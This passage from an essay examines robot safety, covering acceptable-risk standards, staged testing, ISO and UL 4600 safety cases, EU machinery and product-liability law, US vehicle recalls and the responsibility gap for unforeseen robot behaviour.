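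The factors can also conflict, and the list includes no method for weighing them. For example, a delivery robot might reduce the total number of injuries in a town but injure pedestrians who never agreed to its presence.

### The first-generation problem

Lin and colleagues prefer to judge acceptable risk by an objective standard, based on evidence and expert testimony. They reject letting each individual decide, because civilians near a military robot have not volunteered to take the risk. They also doubt that a "reasonable person" standard would work in the confusion of a battlefield.

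This runs into the first-generation problem, because convincing evidence about a new robot's mistakes may not exist until the robot has made them. Lin and colleagues admit that engineers may need to "use the first deaths to determine the level of risk". They propose testing robots in stages. A robot would start in artificial surroundings with no people, pass a series of harder and more realistic tests, and meet civilians only at the end.

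Staged testing is sensible, but it can't eliminate the risk. Testers can't learn how a robot responds to people at a site without any, and dummies behave only in ways the testers have thought of. Lin and colleagues claim that staged testing should resolve most of the concerns about risk, which is hard to reconcile with their later concession that testing cannot catch every error.

Staged testing can limit how many people get hurt before the maker learns of a fault. Suppose a fault injures someone once in every 100 months of a robot's use. It will injure about 100 people in the first month if the maker sells 10,000 robots at once, but only about one if the maker starts with 100 robots. But a fault that injures someone once in every 10,000 months of use has only a 1% chance of appearing in the small fleet's first month, so the maker will probably expand the fleet without finding it.

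The first people to meet the robot could also be volunteers who know the risk, which would deal with consent. But volunteers may not resemble the people who meet the robot later. Healthy adults who have had a safety briefing do not represent children or people with dementia well.

Lin and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's suggestion to use combat robots only in areas of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. This would give the first generation of robots a training ground, but some people stay behind because they are too old, ill or poor to leave.

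### Is "no worse than a human" good enough?

Lin and colleagues would allow the use of armed robots once extensive tests indicated that their mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. A good argument for this standard is that human soldiers make terrible mistakes, and an army that waited for a perfect robot would reject one that made half as many mistakes as its soldiers do. The same argument applies to self-driving cars.

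But robots can lower the average number of injuries while injuring more people in a particular group. Suppose that human drivers injure ten people a year in a town, two of them children, and that robots would injure eight, six of them children, because their software often fails to detect short people. The robots would meet the standard while tripling the number of injured children. The affected-population factor is meant to catch this sort of result, so the standard conflicts with the list of factors it is supposed to apply.

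Comparing robots' and humans' mistakes per task also ignores that robots may change how many tasks get done. If a robot guard injures a bystander once in 1,000 patrols, as often as a human guard, and its owner orders three times as many patrols because they are cheap, three times as many bystanders will be injured. Lin and colleagues consider a similar worry, that robots could make it easier to start wars. They reply that this objection, followed to its logical conclusion, would also mean opposing battlefield medicine. That is a fair reply to a proposed ban on the robots, but it doesn't justify leaving injuries from the extra patrols out of the risk calculation.

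Finally, it may be impractical to show that a robot meets the standard before people rely on it. Deaths are so rare per mile of driving that a maker of self-driving cars would need hundreds of millions of miles to compare them with human drivers. "No worse than a human" is therefore better as a minimum requirement than as a sufficient one. A regulator could apply it separately to children and other vulnerable groups, and still require a repair when a robot makes a mistake that is cheap to prevent.

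### How standards deal with the unforeseen

Engineers have written standards that turn some of these questions into procedures. Older standards for vehicle electronics, such as ISO 26262, deal mainly with malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) attributes these dangers to shortcomings in the intended function or in how engineers have implemented it. For example, emergency braking may work as designed but fail to recognise a pedestrian lying in the road.

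ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether the engineers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous. These examples are illustrations and do not come from the standard:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A pedestrian on a crosswalk in daylight, whom the car detects reliably | A carnival float that nobody has tested, but that the car would avoid |
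| Hazardous | Low sun that blinds the camera | A collision that leaves a pedestrian underneath the car |

Engineers deal with known hazardous situations by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests, and any they find join the known group. They aim to make both groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

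This is a useful way to plan the work, because it gives engineers a reason to keep looking after the car has passed every test on their list. But nobody can count the situations in the unknown group. Engineers can estimate how often such situations will occur from how many of their recent surprises were new, though the estimate holds only for conditions like the ones they tested in.

Whether a hazard counts as "known" also depends on who is asked, and a company can treat a hazard as unknown even when it is recorded in the company's own files. The engineers who tested Mars Polar Lander's legs had seen the false touchdown signals, but the people who reviewed the landing code did not consider them.

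ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, relies more on containment. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, including its tools and fences. The 2025 revision added guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. Much of the protection comes from limits that apply whatever the robot's task software does. For instance, when a technician uses hand controls to move an arm at reduced speed, the standard limits it to 250 millimetres per second. If the arm moves unexpectedly, the technician usually has time to step back or release the controls. Such a low limit works well for an arm bolted to the floor but is impractical for a car.

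Standards for service robots are less complete. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, machines that people wear to help them move, and machines that carry people, but it dates from 2014, before today's learned controllers. Balancing robots pose another problem, because cutting the power makes them fall. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Companies were already selling humanoids by then, but buyers could not ask for a certificate that a robot met a standard on falling, because none was finished.

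### A safety case and a doubt that defeats it

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for self-driving vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case from the maker. The maker can choose its own design and test methods, but has to explain in the safety case why those choices make the product acceptably safe.

A short safety case for the warehouse robot might claim that it will not run into anyone who is staying still in an aisle. Three statements support the claim:

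- The scanner detects any person within 1.5 metres. In 6,000 trials it missed nobody, so the maker can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1 person in 2,000.
- The robot starts to brake within 0.2 seconds. Engineers have measured this with the processor fully loaded.
- The brakes slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second squared. Engineers have tested them on every floor surface, and a latch keeps the arm lowered while the robot drives.

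At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot travels 0.4 metres before it brakes and 1 metre while braking. It therefore stops 0.1 metres short of the person.

Suppose a reviewer points out that the scanner sweeps a flat plane 20 centimetres above the floor. A worker kneeling on a shelf 40 centimetres up and leaning into the aisle would be entirely above that plane, so the robot would not detect them and would hit them at full speed. Engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. All 6,000 trials involved people standing on the floor, so 60,000 more of the same kind would not resolve the doubt. The maker could add a second scanner, keep robots out of aisles where people are working, or narrow the claim to people standing on the floor. If it narrowed the claim, the safety case would no longer cover everyone in the warehouse.

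The example shows that a safety case is more informative than a test score, because a reader can see which statement the doubt affects and what evidence would settle it. The weakness of a safety case is that somebody has to think of the doubt. UL 4600 is meant to help with this through long lists of things to consider, and it requires an independent assessment. However, it does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the maker still has to justify one.

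The people who write a safety case also usually want the product approved. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that its safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Ariane's engineers put similar trust in software from an earlier rocket. A safety case is worth much more if the maker rewards people for finding reasons it might be wrong.

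### European law at the end of 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It will cover factory arms, warehouse robots and many other machines. It excludes cars, as well as machines designed for military or police use, so it would not have applied to most of the vehicles and weapons whose failures are well known.

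Lin and colleagues define risk as the probability of harm. The regulation defines it as a combination of the probability and the degree of injury, which is better because a small chance of death can matter more than a large chance of a bruise. Manufacturers have to assess the risks from intended use and from misuse they can reasonably foresee. They must first try to remove each hazard through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks.

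Several of the rules concern machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's assessment must cover hazards that can be foreseen, at the time of sale, from the intended evolution of that behaviour. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. Manufacturers must also ensure that the machine records data on its safety software's decisions and keeps the data for a year.

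One sentence in the regulation applies directly to unforeseen behaviour: "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". Taken literally, it forbids every dangerous bug, and no maker of a large program can promise that there are none. However, the regulation also accepts that some objectives may be out of reach given the state of the art, and then requires the manufacturer to get as close to them as possible.

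Another two rules are hard for a humanoid to follow together. One is that nothing may impede the stopping of moving parts, and the other is that no moving part, or object the machine is holding, may fall. A humanoid that stops its motors to comply with the first rule is likely to fall or drop what it is holding, which breaks the second.

If a national authority finds that a machine endangers people even though it meets all the requirements, the authority must make the company remove the danger, withdraw the product or recall it. This is probably the regulation's most useful provision for behaviour that nobody predicted, because it applies whether or not the manufacturer could have foreseen the problem.

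The regulation is less clear about which learned systems need an outside check. It requires special assessment procedures for safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", but it does not define that phrase, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. The phrase might cover only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or it might also cover systems whose weights are fixed once training ends.

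The narrow reading fits the words better, but it makes less sense as a safety rule. A fixed network that has learned to recognise orange vests instead of people is dangerous from its first day, even though it never evolves. It would still get some scrutiny, because devices that detect people are on a separate list of products with their own, less strict assessment procedures. Under those procedures, a manufacturer that follows recognised standards may be able to do the assessment itself.

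Several industry associations cited such uncertainty in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) and asked for the independent checks to start at least 24 months after official guidance was final. The European trade union confederation, ETUC, opposed any delay. The associations had reason to complain about the missing definition, but two years without independent checks would have left the workers beside the machines to bear the risk created by the ambiguity.

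The EU's AI Act was due to impose further duties for high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws.

The same amendment removed machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months after January 2027, AI in machinery will have to meet the regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour but not the added requirements.

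### American recalls

US law puts less emphasis on approval before sale. Car makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and regulators step in mainly when a defect appears. Under a law dating from 1966, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), notify owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate a suspected defect and order a recall.

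In 2016 NHTSA published guidance confirming that these powers extend to software. The manufacturer can often carry out a recall by sending the repair over the air, as robotaxi companies have done. The law requires a recall if the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if nobody foresaw the behaviour or has been injured, as in the 2026 recalls over flooded roads and closed freeway lanes.

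Recalls are a practical response to the first-generation problem, because one car's mistake can lead to a repair for the whole fleet. But they begin only after the mistake, and they work only if someone reports it and the repair succeeds. NHTSA's powers also cover only vehicles and their equipment. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of household robots, while workplace regulators deal mainly with the employers who use industrial ones.

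### Who answers for behaviour nobody foresaw?

A recall may prevent further injuries, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the first one. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody may be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. He reasoned that the programmers could not predict the weapon's actions, the commander did not choose them, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is immoral, because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war.

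Lin and colleagues reply that a robot chooses only the means to goals that people set. Learning can improve the means, but a properly built robot cannot rewrite its goals. They therefore consider the robot a tool and blame the commander who chose to use it for what it does. The exception is deliberate misprogramming or a manufacturing fault that the commander did not know about, for which they hold the programmer or manufacturer responsible.

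The reply identifies someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that blaming them is fair. A robot can do serious harm through the way it pursues a harmless goal. The Cruise car, for example, dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. A commander who has been told that a robot passed its tests may have no better idea of what it will do than anyone else. Lin and colleagues later concede that always blaming the commander may be too simple, for instance when poor testing missed a design problem.

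A better reply to Sparrow is that people can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. An engineer who releases a million lines of code should expect some dangerous faults to remain, even without knowing where they are, and can limit the robot's speed, add monitors and start with a small fleet. Cruise could have made its cars wait after a crash without foreseeing that a pedestrian might be trapped underneath. We can hold people responsible for those decisions. The responsibility gap remains only where they took every reasonable precaution and the robot did harm anyway.

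Blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the machine. After the 2018 crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which settled with the victim's family. The operator, who had been watching a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The operator was at fault, but the court case did not address Uber's poor supervision of its operators.

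Compensation is a separate question from blame. Lin and colleagues explain product liability mainly in terms of negligence, which is a manufacturer's failure to warn of a known danger or to take proper care against a foreseeable one. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it followed industry practice. This defence is troubling for a new kind of robot, because the whole industry may be overlooking the same hazard.

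A court can also divide responsibility for an injury, for example by finding a robot's maker 90% responsible and the supplier of its camera 10%. Where the law makes them jointly liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. If the damages are €500,000 and the maker is bankrupt, the supplier may have to pay all of it. This protects victims when several companies' components have interacted badly, though it can be hard on a small supplier.

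Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. American courts have applied this principle to products since the 1960s, so the responsibility gap in civil law was already narrower than it would be under negligence alone. For design defects, however, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, so foreseeability still matters in these cases.

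Europe has had strict product liability since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends the definition of a product to software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Robots sold earlier stay under the old rules. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law.

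A product is defective if it is less safe than people can rightly expect. The original proposal, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, required courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after deployment, and the final directive keeps this requirement. Under the directive, a court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer then has to disprove it.

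This would help someone injured by a learned controller, whose engineers may be unable to explain the movement. But the directive still lets manufacturers defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove that defence in some circumstances. Where it remains, someone injured by an undiscoverable fault may get nothing. The defence should rarely succeed for a fault that a longer test would have exposed, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the manufacturer knew.

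Strict liability helps least with the weapons that Sparrow wrote about. US courts often shield a contractor that built military equipment to the government's specifications, and soldiers generally cannot sue the US government for injuries connected with their service. Civilians harmed abroad by a military robot would also struggle to win damages in a US court.
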